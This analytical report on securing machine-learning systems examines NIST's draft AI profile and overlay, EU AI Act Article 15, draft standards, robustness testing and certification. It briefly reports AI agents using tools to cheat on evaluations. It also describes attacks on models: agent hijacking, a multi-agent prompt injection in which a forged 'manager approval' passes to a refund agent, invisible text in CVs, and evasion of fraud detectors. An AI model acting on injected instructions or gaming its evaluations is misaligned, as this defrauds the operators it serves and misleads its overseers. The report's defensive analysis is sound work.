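CVSS rates an attack as complex if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. A disguise that works on one payment in five fits that description, but the merchant can try again, which makes the attack look simple. Two competent analysts who agree that the integrity loss is low could therefore score the same weakness at 3.1 and 4.3, and a company that fixes only flaws rated 4 or higher would fix it only if it scored 4.3. The formula has no input for how often an attack succeeds, and neither does the newer version 4.0.

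In NIST's draft profile, Megas and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They write that vulnerabilities in AI are harder to identify, verify, diagnose and document than those in other systems, and that some are inherent to the model or its training data. They give top priority to recording new kinds of vulnerability, such as adversarial inputs, but the lowest priority to handling outsiders' vulnerability reports, for which they say only that standard practices apply.

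Under standard practice, a researcher reports a flaw privately and waits to publish until the supplier has fixed it. But a supplier can't promise to fix a weakness inherent to the model, and can't update copies of the weights that customers have downloaded. A disclosure process for models should therefore also cover advice on limiting the damage, which users can follow even without a fix.

### Patches that move the problem

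The three-feature fraud detector lets through a €300 payment abroad, the first in the hour, because its score is −0.5. Suppose several thefts of this kind come to light and the processor retrains the model until the weight on foreign payments rises from 1.5 to 2.1. The same payment now scores 0.1, so the detector blocks it. The change also lowers the limit for every first payment abroad from €425 to €275, so the detector now blocks honest holidaymakers who spend between those amounts, while the thief can still get a €270 payment through.

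An ordinary patch can also break things, but a programmer can usually predict its effects by reading the changed lines. Megas and colleagues warn that even a small change to an AI system may carry risks that nobody can know in advance, and that making the change and testing the result may be the only way to learn its effect. They recommend version control for training data and settings as well as code. This is a good use of a conventional control, though it only records changes and doesn't repair the system.

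The same problem affects guardrails, the filters and extra training that developers add to stop a language model from misbehaving. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) gives the argument behind the proof that NIST announced in June. The version of Gödel's theorem that Vassilev uses implies that any procedure for checking mathematical statements will fail to establish some true statement. Vassilev adapts this to adversarial prompts and concludes that no set of guardrails can robustly enforce a policy on what a model may do. Each new guardrail may block many attacks, but some prompt will always get past the whole set. The result doesn't show how long an attacker would need to find that prompt, which may matter more to a company than whether one exists.

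Patching works much better on the software around a model than on the model itself. CAISI, NIST's centre for AI testing, has reported vulnerabilities to three leading American AI companies, and NIST says the companies fixed all of them. One report concerned an agent in OpenAI's ChatGPT. OpenAI says CAISI combined ordinary software flaws with agent hijacking to take control of the computer the agent was using, and that the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The attack needed both parts, so repairing the software was enough to stop it, even though the model could still follow hostile instructions.

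### A boundary that outsiders have to cross

Access control is the conventional safeguard that fits learned models best, because a model's weights, training data and training programs are stored in files and accessed through accounts like any others. Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program gets only the rights its task requires. If the processor lets only one program write to the model file and only one team approve new training data, an intruder with a salesperson's password can't do either.

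Access control doesn't stop a fraud ring from getting its thefts recorded as honest payments, because those records arrive through the proper channel. A thief at a shop terminal is also technically an authorised user, and a fraud detector must accept input from untrustworthy people to do its job.

Access rules are also harder to enforce when a model sits between a user and the data. Megas and colleagues compare two search services. One sends fixed queries to a database, so its owner can control exactly what comes back. The other uses AI to search by meaning, so its owner is less certain what it will retrieve and share. Ordinary software can restore some of this control by excluding documents the user isn't allowed to see before the search begins.

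Megas and colleagues also offer a rule, missing from the ETSI baseline, that a model is generally as sensitive as the data it learned from and the data it can reach in use. Under that rule, the hospital that trained a treatment model on its HIV patients would have had to guard the model as strictly as their medical files, and couldn't have put it on a public website without further protection. The rule is too strict for a model with four weights or one trained with a small ε, but it leaves the owner to show that a model is less sensitive than its data.

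### Tests with a short life

In a penetration test, an organisation pays specialists to try to break into its systems. If they get in through a software flaw, the same steps will normally work again until the organisation fixes it. The organisation can then repeat those steps to confirm that they fail.

The fraud detector meets this condition as long as its weights stay frozen, because the same payment always gets the same score. Language models often choose among likely words at random, so one failed attempt is weak evidence that an attack doesn't work. Suppose an injection makes the refund agent pay out in 2% of attempts. A tester who tries it 25 times has a 60% chance of never seeing a payout. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the tester needs 149 attempts, and testing 30 such attacks would take 4,470. A company that changes its model every month would have to repeat all of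 these attempts after each change, because the old results apply to a model it no longer uses.

Software can run thousands of attempts overnight, so the volume is manageable. A bigger problem is that the tests cover only attacks somebody has thought of, as CAISI's exercise with new hijacking attacks showed. Agents can also distort results by using their tools to cheat on evaluations. CAISI has published examples of this, so testers have to read the records of a run as well as its score.

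The profile says little about this. Megas and colleagues mention red-team exercises against AI systems and joint tests with suppliers of models and data. But for securing AI systems, they give learning from security tests the lowest priority and again refer readers to standard practice. A company could follow this advice by testing once a year, which may be reasonable for a server but is too infrequent for a model that changes monthly.

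### Inventories and recovery

An inventory of software components lets a company find every system that contains a faulty library, including machine learning systems, which depend on many libraries. If a downloaded model turns out to have a backdoor, the inventory can also show which products were built on it. The company can learn much less from the inventory about how a model behaves. Two models with the same libraries, design and data can have different weights because training starts from random numbers, so an attack on one may fail on the other.

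Megas and colleagues accept standard practice for software inventories but note that AI inside a purchased product can be hard to spot. They give data inventories top priority and want them to record where datasets came from and how the training program altered the data in memory. An ordinary inventory would miss those alterations because nobody saves them as files.

Recovery is closer to conventional practice. Megas and colleagues advise that after an incident, companies cut the model's access to data, tools and networks, find the cause in the logs, and restore a stable earlier version of the model and perhaps of its dataset. This suits a model that somebody poisoned on a known date, but a fraud detector restored in June from a March copy loses its training on three months of new frauds. Restoring an earlier version also does nothing against evasion, since that version probably has the same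 weakness. Nor does it retrieve personal data that an attacker has already extracted.

*Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a NIST bulletin issued on 2 November, summarises a May meeting with more than 400 participants. NIST lists as future work updating its incident-response guidelines, improving evidence collection, and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. If a bank runs the processor's fraud detector, the bank holds the logs and the processor holds the training data, so neither can trace a backdoor alone.

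### What the draft overlay asks for

NIST's (2026) annotated outline, issued in January, shows how the SP 800-53 catalogue might apply to predictive AI. NIST worked out eleven controls as examples and listed 48 more that it might include. It assumes that an organisation already has a security programme and has applied the catalogue's baseline for moderate-impact systems. Five of the eleven examples are in that baseline, and the other six would be new to an organisation that had applied only the baseline.

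| Control | What the draft adds | Attacks it cites |
|---|---|---|
| AC-06, least privilege | Minimum rights and separate identities for people, models and training programs | Data and model poisoning |
| CM-02, baseline configuration | A record of model designs, libraries, data pipelines and settings | Targeted and model poisoning |
| CM-04, impact analyses | Analysis of how a change affects the model's behaviour | Evasion |
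| RA-05, vulnerability scanning | Attention to machine-learning components; timing of scans | Targeted and model poisoning |
| SA-11(02), threat modelling | Tracking of vulnerabilities in models, datasets and tools | Data poisoning, evasion, supply-chain attacks |
| SA-15(01), quality metrics | Measures of resilience that a model should meet before deployment | Evasion |
| SA-15(08), reuse of threat information | Lessons from systems already in use | Evasion |
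| SC-05(03), denial-of-service monitoring | Monitoring for corrupting data, altered inputs and uncontrolled queries | Model extraction |
| SC-07(10), preventing exfiltration | Tests of whether normal use reveals the model or its training data | Model extraction and privacy attacks |
| SI-03(08), unauthorised commands | Inspection of inputs for system commands | Model poisoning |
| SI-04(02), real-time monitoring | Alerts for poisoning, evasion and unusual responses | Model extraction |

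Each control in the catalogue has a requirement, which sets out what an organisation has to do, and a discussion, which explains it. NIST's additions for AI are almost entirely in the discussions. The one exception is RA-05, where NIST also fills in a blank about when to scan. Organisations should scan at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals they choose according to risk. None of the eleven requirements changes. An agency that already meets a control could therefore argue that it has little more to do, although an assessor would probably expect it to have considered the new text.

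Some of the links between controls and attacks are puzzling. The discussion of real-time monitoring mentions poisoning and evasion, but the entry cites only model extraction. The entry on unauthorised commands compares its input checks to the detection of SQL injection. Such a check would block a system command sent in place of a payment, but it would not catch an adversarial example, which is a valid payment. None of the eleven entries cites the taxonomy's identifiers for backdoor poisoning or black-box evasion.

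NIST developed the examples around two uses of predictive AI, one that predicts when machinery will need repair and one that screens job applications and learns from later interviews and hires. An applicant could copy phrases from the job advertisement into a CV in white text, invisible to a human reader, to make the screening model rank the CV higher. Least privilege, command inspection and exfiltration tests would not stop this, because the applicant has used the public form as intended and sent no command, and no data has leaked.

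The control on quality metrics comes closest to addressing the model itself, because NIST doesn't expect an organisation to deploy a model that misses its targets for resilience against known attacks. But the organisation sets the targets, and the control doesn't specify how to change a model that fails. The 48 further candidates include input checks, output filters, penetration tests, fail-safe procedures and differential privacy, which could change how a model learns. They also include automatic voltage controls for power equipment, which suggests that NIST hadn't yet narrowed the list. None of the 59 controls calls for adversarial training or for removing a backdoor from a model's weights, so the only safeguards against evasion and backdoors are outside the model.

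This may partly be because NIST started from SP 800-53, a catalogue of controls for information systems in general. NIST asked reviewers whether the overlay needs controls that the catalogue lacks. It would be sensible to add at least one that requires an organisation to test each retrained model against specified attacks and withhold the model if they succeed too often.

NIST missed its target of publishing a full draft for public comment by the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, which ended on 30 June. According to the outline, NIST plans to finish the whole series in 2027, if resources allow.

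### One AI directing another

The Cyber AI Profile takes the same approach as the overlay, but more generally. It proposes a priority from 1 (high) to 3 for each outcome in the Cybersecurity Framework. NIST (2026) described these priorities, in a paper for an April working session, as a way to help organisations decide which outcomes to tackle sooner. The part of the draft about identifying risks covers 21 outcomes, and for ten of them the advice on securing AI systems is essentially that standard cybersecurity practices apply.

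Some practitioners found the draft too basic. Melissa Ruzzi, director of AI at the security company AppOmni, said in SiliconANGLE's *NIST releases draft AI cybersecurity framework profile to guide secure AI adoption* (2025) that it offers no guidance for systems in which one AI directs another or agents call on other AI tools. In such systems, she said, an AI chooses the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), so people can't control them as predictably as some of the guidance suggests. She called the draft great guidance for people without much expertise in AI security.

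Ruzzi works for a company that sells security products, but others shared her concern. NIST listed guidance on multi-agent and dynamic autonomous systems among the main themes in the early comments on securing AI. The draft mentions several agents working together, as an opportunity for defenders. It also recommends giving each AI system its own identity and the fewest possible permissions, which is useful but addresses agents one at a time.

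The payment processor could follow that advice and still lose money. Suppose one agent reads complaint forms but cannot issue payments, and a second agent issues refunds but never receives a customer's text directly. Each has only the permissions it needs. A fraudster writes a form that makes the first agent report "manager has approved €900", and the second agent accepts the message because it comes from a known agent with a valid identity. Every access check passes. To prevent this, the processor would have to track where information came from as it moves between agents and treat the first agent's message as no more trustworthy than the form behind it.

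NIST has planned an overlay for single-agent and multi-agent systems to address this gap, but it proposes to release it last, after the volumes on predictive AI, generative AI and developers. Its draft taxonomy, published in November, focuses on agents and should help engineers name such attacks, but it does not provide controls that companies already running several agents together can install.

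### Measuring the gaps

A few researchers have tried to quantify what frameworks omit. In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues audited NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, an AI and data protection toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, and a checklist for trustworthy AI by a European Commission expert group. They identified 136 concerns across the three documents and combined their ratings into four measures, which cover the severity of the risks, the potential for attack, the share of serious concerns that remain even if a company complies, and the underlying causes.

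In one analysis, the NIST framework left 69.23% of the identified risks unaddressed, and 80% of the high-risk concerns in the British toolkit remained unresolved. The analysis attributed the problems to poorly defined processes in the European checklist and weak guidance on implementation in the other two.

The list of concerns is probably more useful than the percentages. With at most 136 concerns, reclassifying a single one would move a percentage by at least 0.7 points, so the two decimal places overstate the method's precision. The result also depends on how the researchers divided up the problems. Splitting one missing safeguard into three concerns would have widened the gap without any change to the document. None of the three documents is a catalogue of security controls, so some of the missing detail belongs in other publications such as SP 800-53.

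The main limitation of these measures is that they describe documents rather than systems. A company may do more than a vague framework requires, or follow a detailed one badly. Counting the attack identifiers in NIST's overlay has the same limitation, because an identifier beside a control shows only that somebody saw a connection between them. A more informative test would be to build two copies of the fraud detector, secure one according to a framework and the other with ordinary good practice, and pay the same team to attack both. The difference in losses would show what the framework adds.

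### Attackers who don't compute gradients

The best reply to the critics is that most attackers don't need sophisticated methods. In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue from three case studies that real attackers use simple tactics against systems that contain learned models, and that this is why security staff have given adversarial machine learning a low priority. They want researchers to consider what an attack costs and whether a cheaper one would work. Anderson also helped write the NIST taxonomy.

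Some well-known incidents fit this view. In January 2025, for example, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could access without a password. It contained chat histories and secret keys. An attacker who could read customers' conversations there had no reason to extract them from a model, and any of the older frameworks would have required a password.

Survey data weakly supports the same conclusion. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025) covers 600 organisations that had suffered breaches. Thirteen per cent reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those said they had lacked proper access controls for AI. But that is only about 78 organisations, and IBM sells security services. The 97% figure also doesn't show that better access controls would have prevented the breaches, because nearly all the other organisations may have lacked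 them too.

Public records can't settle the question either. Garraghan's 2024 review found few real incidents. Victims may also miss attacks on models, because a fraudulent payment that successfully evades a model looks normal, while a stolen password leaves a suspicious login. Records are therefore likely to overstate the share of ordinary break-ins. NIST still lists sharing information about incidents as future work.

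The evidence from Apruzzese and colleagues also supports conventional controls less than it first appears to. In their case study of the commercial phishing-page detector described earlier, the attackers computed no gradients, but they still attacked the model through its input. A password, a software patch or a component inventory wouldn't have stopped them. Attackers' use of simple methods is a good reason to test models against those methods, but only sometimes a reason to rely on conventional controls.

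Suppose a company suffers 100 successful attacks a year on its AI systems, 90 through stolen passwords and badly configured servers and 10 through crafted inputs. If conventional controls stop 80% of the first group and none of the second, 28 attacks remain. The company has prevented 72% of its incidents without changing its models, probably at a lower cost than adversarial training. But crafted inputs now account for more than a third of the attacks that succeed, and spending more on password security will do little to stop them.

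How much of the risk conventional controls cover depends on the system. An internal model that predicts machine failures receives few hostile inputs, so conventional controls may cover most of its risk. A fraud detector receives inputs from thieves every day, and its owner should expect most of the losses to come through the model even if the servers are perfectly secure. An overlay that assumes moderate impact for every system can't reflect this difference. At the January workshop, NIST asked participants whether the moderate baseline adequately captures the risks of AI systems. NIST could start by asking organisations how many of a model's inputs come from people with a reason to deceive it.

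## What would show that a model is robust enough

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to resist attacks on the model itself, but it doesn't set a test they must pass. When the requirement starts to apply to loan models in December 2027, a bank that has built its own model will need evidence that it resists attacks. The bank could try published attacks on the model, pay specialists to invent new ones, or prove mathematically that certain changes to a loan application can't alter the decision. None of these methods covers every attack, so somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough.

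### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 15 requires the provider to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and declare it in the instructions for use. For robustness, the system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, such as another program sending the loan model an income in cents instead of euros. The provider of a system that keeps learning must also guard against feedback loops. If the loan model refuses everyone in one district, it gets no repayment data from there, and further training may reinforce its mistake.

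The cybersecurity duty covers attempts by outsiders to change a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. The article lists five AI-specific problems: data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples (or "model evasion"), confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Providers must, "where appropriate", include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for them.

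A rule that requires an "appropriate" level allows the strength of protection to vary with the system, but a provider can leave a measure out altogether if the rule requires it only "where appropriate". A bank that trains only on its own repayment records could argue, probably correctly, that it needs no defence against poisoned web pages. It could also argue that adversarial training would reduce accuracy too much, but an outsider would find that claim much harder to judge.

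The wording of Article 15 can also mislead engineers. Researchers call resistance to crafted inputs "adversarial robustness", but the article puts it under cybersecurity and uses "robustness" mainly for resistance to accidental errors. A supplier could truthfully call a model robust in the Act's sense after testing it only on typing errors and missing fields.

Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, split Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements. Only 27 directly address risks specific to AI, and the rest concern processes and documents. Article 15 is unusually technical, with six of its eight requirements among those 27, but Schnitzer and colleagues found that it covers accuracy and robustness in less detail than the attacks it names. The counts are approximate because the four people who sorted the requirements came from one institution and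 agreed least often about which ones were specific to AI.

### How a standard creates a presumption

A provider can follow a harmonised standard instead of arguing from first principles about what is "appropriate". Once the European Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, following it gives a presumption of conformity. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that it reviews each finished standard before deciding whether to cite it. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers, as the Commission notes in its request for the AI standards. An authority can still challenge the system, but it has to show what is wrong with it.

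EN 18286, the first AI standard to complete this process, took about a year from the start of public comments. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that the enquiry, in which national members comment and vote, would open within weeks. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) reported that the standard was published in July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, gives 14 October as the date it became applicable as a harmonised standard. EN 18286 covers quality management, or how a provider organises its work, so following it creates no presumption that a model can withstand an attack.

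The content of the cybersecurity standard matters even more because the bank will assess its own loan model. The Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes into use. A notified body (an independent organisation approved by a national authority) assesses some systems, but for credit scoring and most other uses in Annex III, the provider does the assessment internally. If the standard didn't set a pass mark, the bank would decide how robust its model had to be and then judge whether it met that level.

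### The draft standard for Article 15

The standard meant to support Article 15's cybersecurity duty, prEN 18282, is still a draft. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), sent out for enquiry in May 2026, carries a warning that it may change without notice and should not be referred to as a European Standard. Comments in Germany closed on 15 July, according to the German standards body's catalogue entry, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). If the draft moves as fast as EN 18286 did, the Commission could cite it in spring 2027, a few months before the duties begin.

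The draft follows Article 15 closely. For each of the five problems the article names, it has separate headings for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling an attack. It also defines terms that the Act leaves undefined. For example, confidentiality attacks include model inversion, membership inference and model extraction, and data poisoning extends to documents that a system retrieves while in use. The draft doesn't cover conventional security. Companies may apply the draft to systems that aren't high-risk, so the payment processor could use it for its fraud detector.

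The chapter on testing has headings for poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality and red-team exercises. It also has one for what a tester should assume the attacker knows, which the ETSI baseline lacks. Another heading is for acceptance criteria, but these share a single page with two other testing topics and the start of the next chapter, so they are unlikely to include thresholds for different kinds of systems. The introduction also allows a provider to replace a technique that isn't "reasonably attainable" with another measure and justify the choice in its own documentation.

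National members may not get another chance to correct this before publication. Under the accelerated procedure, a positive enquiry allows CEN and CENELEC to skip the formal vote, and they hold any comments for the next version. CEN-CENELEC describes this as exceptional and temporary. Having a standard in time would help providers, but the first version could then create a legal presumption despite containing known faults.

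ETSI's guide to conformity, TS 104 216, may help assessors test a model against the ETSI baseline. Wired-Gov, a British public-sector news site, described it in January 2026 as still in development. Like the baseline, it would create no presumption of conformity with Article 15.

### Resisting attacks that others have published

Running known attacks is the easiest way to get evidence about a model's robustness. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review by an independent researcher who also offers his own testing software, describes AutoAttack, a package in which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein combined four attacks. The package has no settings, so a developer can't weaken it by accident or on purpose. In 2020, Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 models with published defences. In all but one case, the models' robust accuracy (the share of inputs they still got right under attack) was lower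 than the original researchers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

A fixed package of attacks, such as AutoAttack, is a sensible minimum test because it makes results comparable, but it goes out of date. A later attack did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. A developer can also train a model to resist the attacks in the package without making it much safer against other attacks.

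Average robust accuracy can also overstate how well a model resists an attacker who can choose among several attacks. Suppose three attacks each succeed on 20 of 100 loan applications, for an average robust accuracy of 80%. If all three succeed on the same 20, worst-case robust accuracy is also 80%. If they succeed on three groups of 20 with no overlap, the attacker can succeed on 60, and worst-case robust accuracy is 40%. Talluri found a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case results on leading image models. In an earlier study he cites, researchers tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths, and in the worst case the models did worse than random guessing.

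### Resisting a tester who knows the defence

Diffusion purification is a recent example of a defence that failed against adaptive attacks. It adds noise to a suspicious image, then uses a generative model to clean it before classification. The defence did well in early tests, but according to Talluri, the testers had calculated gradients incorrectly through the many cleaning steps and had tried too few random draws. When other researchers corrected both mistakes, the defence failed, even in a version that took a majority vote over several cleaned copies.

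This evidence is stronger than what a fixed package provides, but harder to standardise because the result depends on the testers' skill and how long they keep trying. A finding of "no successful attack" therefore means little without a record of both. AI agents may make such tests cheaper. In a 2025 benchmark that Talluri cites, the best agent broke 75% of simplified defences written in the style of hacking exercises but only 13% of defences in real research code. Those agents are well over a year old, and current ones would probably do better, whether attackers or testers use them.

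Compliance checks can easily miss the difference between running a test and passing it. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act into activities that an assessor could verify. For robustness to attacks, it lists only one activity, examining whether the provider conducts adversarial testing. A bank could satisfy that check even if its red team broke the loan model every time.

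### What a mathematical certificate proves

A certificate covers every attack within stated limits, including attacks not yet invented. Randomised smoothing is one of the few methods that can produce certificates for large models. The developer adds random noise from a bell curve to every feature of an input, records the model's answer, and repeats this thousands of times with fresh noise. The most common answer becomes the decision.

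Let σ (sigma) be the standard deviation of the noise, pA a lower bound on the probability of the most common answer, and pB an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. The certified radius is

R = (σ/2) × (z(pA) − z(pB)),

where z is the inverse of the normal distribution function and converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, z gives 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. No change to the input with a total length below 0.64 can alter the decision. The length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each feature.

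The formula comes from a worst-case argument. Moving the input by a distance d moves all its noisy copies by d/σ standard deviations. At worst, this lowers the leading answer from z(pA) to z(pA) − d/σ and raises the runner-up from z(pB) to z(pB) + d/σ. The two become equal when d = R, so the leading answer still wins at any shorter distance.

The fraud detector with 1,000 features shows what such a certificate covers. Its weights were all 0.1 or −0.1, and a thief got a payment with a score of 0.8 through by changing every feature by 0.01. Noise with σ = 0.5 typically shifts the score by 0.1 × 0.5 × √1,000, or about 1.58, so the detector blocks 69% of the noisy copies of that payment, which gives a radius of 0.25. The thief's changes have a total length of 0.01 × √1,000, or 0.32, so the certificate does not cover them. If the detector blocked 90% of the noisy copies of another payment, the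 radius would be 0.64 and the same attack would be certain to fail.

Changing nine features by one unit each moves the input a distance of 3, far outside either radius. The certificate applies only to this payment, so each new payment needs its own. A certified decision can still be wrong about an honest customer. The certificate also doesn't cover a thief who splits one payment into several, a rival who copies the model, or an attacker who poisoned the training data. It doesn't cover prompt injection either, because the attacker isn't limited to small changes.

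Certificates also take a lot of computation. If all 100 noisy copies get the same answer, the developer can be 99.9% confident only that pA is at least 0.93, which limits the radius to 0.75. If 10,000 copies agree, the limit rises to 1.6. Running that many copies is practical for a loan model but hardly for a chatbot. More noise can increase the radius, but it also hides details the model needs, so pA falls and the model makes more mistakes.

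Image models can still be certified only against small changes, far smaller than those made by stickers on a road sign. In 2023, a team that included Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr published a smoothing method that certified correct answers for 71% of test photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, at a radius of 0.5. A typical photograph in such tests has about 150,000 colour values between 0 and 1. Spread evenly, a change of length 0.5 alters each value by about 0.0013, or a third of one brightness step on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

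The software that produces certificates can be wrong too. Talluri cites SoundnessBench, a set of test problems that revealed bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks. An assessor who accepts a certificate should therefore ask who checked the program that produced it.

### Reasons to doubt that full robustness is possible

In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge the loss of accuracy and the broken defences, and they don't suggest that better engineering will soon remove these problems. They also acknowledge that results from different papers are often impossible to compare because the researchers made different assumptions, so any fixed figure for "state of the art" robustness is hard to defend.

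Some theoretical results suggest that the difficulty is fundamental. Imagine a model whose inputs have 1,000 features, each following a standard bell curve, and which errs on 1% of inputs. A theorem about bell curves says that the share of inputs within a distance r of some error is at least

N(z(0.01) + r),

where N is the normal distribution function. Since z(0.01) is −2.33, at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33 of an input that the model gets wrong. A typical input lies about √1,000, or 32, from the centre, so an attacker needs to change it by only about 7% of that distance. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% increases the distance only to 3.09.

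Real data doesn't follow 1,000 independent bell curves, so the theorem doesn't prove that loan models or image classifiers are bound to fail. People also recognise faces and road signs despite small changes, which suggests that much better models are possible. But the example shows why a very accurate model can have errors close to most of its inputs. A law that required resistance to every small change might be impossible for any provider to meet.

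### The case against vague requirements

In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed criticism of the current wording. They argue that robustness isn't a fixed property of a system, and that anyone making a claim about it must specify which aspect of performance has to remain stable ("robustness of what") and which changes the system has to withstand ("robustness to what"). Article 15 specifies neither for a given product.

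Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of medical image classifiers. In one, researchers tested a model for detecting kidney cancer in tissue samples against six adversarial attacks, each at three strengths. In the other, researchers trained a model to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays of Chinese patients, then tested it on X-rays of American patients. Both teams used the same kind of network and the same measure of performance, but a model could pass either test and fail the other.

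The environment matters just as much for agents. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude model ran an office vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but when the same system ran a machine at the Wall Street Journal, it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. Gardhouse and colleagues consider accuracy, consistency and robustness poorly suited to measuring how well an agent performs. The experiment at least shows that an agent's success in one office is weak evidence of how it will perform in another.

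Tamponi and colleagues also doubt that the planned robustness standards will fill the gap. Those standards mostly cover neural networks as a single group and give little detail on particular uses. Yet the Commission has requested concrete, verifiable specifications, including testing procedures and a range of technical options. Its research centre has asked for a small number of general requirements that are also clear enough for specific uses. Tamponi and colleagues consider that combination hardly feasible.

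Vague standards are worse when outsiders can't easily read them or see who wrote them. Copyright restricts access to standards, and DIN charges at least €149.80 for the cybersecurity draft. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 for more openness about how the organisations develop standards. If industry experts write a flexible standard in private and providers then apply it to themselves, the public has little reason to trust the resulting presumption.

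Part of this criticism is out of date, because Tamponi and colleagues wrote before the draft of prEN 18282 appeared. The draft requires providers to identify relevant threats, and it covers attacker knowledge and acceptance criteria. It still appears to leave most of the choices to the provider.

### The case for flexible wording

Legislators had good reasons not to put numbers in Article 15. When the Commission proposed the Act, most research on evasion concerned images. A threshold for altered pixels would not have covered prompt injection, and changing an EU regulation takes years. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that other EU product laws also set general requirements and leave technical specifications to standards, because the state of the art keeps changing.

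A single threshold would also ignore how likely each system is to be attacked. Loan applicants have a reason to deceive a credit model, but patients rarely have a reason to disguise a tumour. Requiring the same adversarial training for both could make the medical model less accurate, and some patients would then be misdiagnosed to guard against an unlikely attack.

Providers have an incentive to optimise for a precise test. A flexible duty can grow stricter as attacks improve, but under a fixed test, a bank that passed in 2027 might claim in 2030 that it had done everything the law required. Flexibility also helps small providers, who may be able to reduce a risk more cheaply by limiting what a system can do than by making the model more resistant.

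These are convincing reasons for flexible wording in the law, but much weaker ones for flexible wording in the standard, which is meant to supply the missing detail. Article 15 requires measures "where appropriate", and the draft standard repeats the phrase, so the provider decides what it means. Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards with more specific ones beneath them, and a public repository of tests that experts can update quickly. The layers are a good idea, but the repository would need dated editions, because a provider can't show that it complies with a list that has just changed.

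### Writing a requirement that a model can fail

A standard could require every provider to specify the same details without dictating the same numbers. For the bank's loan model, those details might look like this.

| Detail to specify | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision that must stay the same | Refusal of an applicant who is unlikely to repay |
| Attacker's knowledge | The list of features and 1,000 past decisions, but not the weights |
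| Permitted changes | Up to €5,000 borrowed to raise the account balance for a month; a reworded job title; no change to repayment history |
| Effort | Two specialists for ten days, with 10,000 queries |
| Tester | Independent of the developers and fully informed about the defences |
| Pass mark | The attacker can turn fewer than 2% of refusals into approvals, using whichever attack works best on each |
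| Accuracy | A loss of at most one percentage point on unaltered applications |
| Repetition | After each retraining and whenever a relevant new attack appears |

The test needs the accuracy condition because a model that refused everybody would pass the rest of it. The permitted changes describe what an applicant can actually do, which a limit on mathematical distance often fails to capture. For numerical features such as the account balance, the bank could replace part of the test with a certificate if the certified radius covered the permitted change.

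The pass mark also needs a sample size. If the testers attack 500 randomly chosen refusals, the bank can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 2% only when no more than four become approvals. This confidence applies only to applications like those in the sample and to attacks that the testers could devise in ten days. The last row matters because this confidence does not cover an attack that somebody discovers next year.

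Choosing 2% as the pass mark is a judgment that mathematics can't settle. If 1,000 unsuitable applicants tried the attack, up to 20 would get a loan. At an average loss of €8,000 each, the bank would lose up to €160,000, and some of those borrowers would end up with debts they couldn't repay. A stricter pass mark would reduce that harm but might lead the bank to refuse more people who would have repaid. The bank has an interest in where the pass mark is set, so a public authority should at least set the minimum.

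## Rules for medicine, finance, vehicles and defence

In medicine and road transport, a public authority can already decide that a product isn't safe enough to sell. General frameworks such as the ETSI baseline have to suit every industry, so they leave most judgments about acceptable risk to the operator. A sector rule can specify the harm it is meant to prevent, such as a missed tumour or a crash. It can also give a regulator the power to refuse approval and require the manufacturer to monitor the product after sale. These powers help against attacks on machine-learning models only if the regulator treats such attacks as part of its job.

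### A draft that medical reviewers already use

Among sector regulators, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has written about these attacks in the most detail. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA regulates only some healthcare uses of AI as medical devices, including software that serves a medical purpose by itself and software built into a machine such as a scanner.

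In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices. Its cybersecurity chapter lists data poisoning, "model inversion/stealing", evasion and data leakage as threats, and links poisoning to the risk of wrong diagnoses. It also lists overfitting, bias and performance drift, which are better described as possible results of an attack than as separate attacks. The entry on inversion and stealing says that attackers use forged or altered data, but an attacker can steal a model without such data. For example, a merchant could copy a fraud detector using ordinary payments.

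In its draft, the FDA asks manufacturers to explain why their security tests suit the model's risks. They should at least run penetration tests and fuzz tests, which feed software malformed input to see whether it fails. An adversarial scan is a valid image file, so a fuzz test would probably miss it. Against evasion, the FDA suggests strict input checks and adversarial training. This goes further than NIST's draft overlay, which leaves out adversarial training. Some of the FDA's other suggestions are odd, such as using watermarks against forged data, since a watermark only helps to prove who owns a model.

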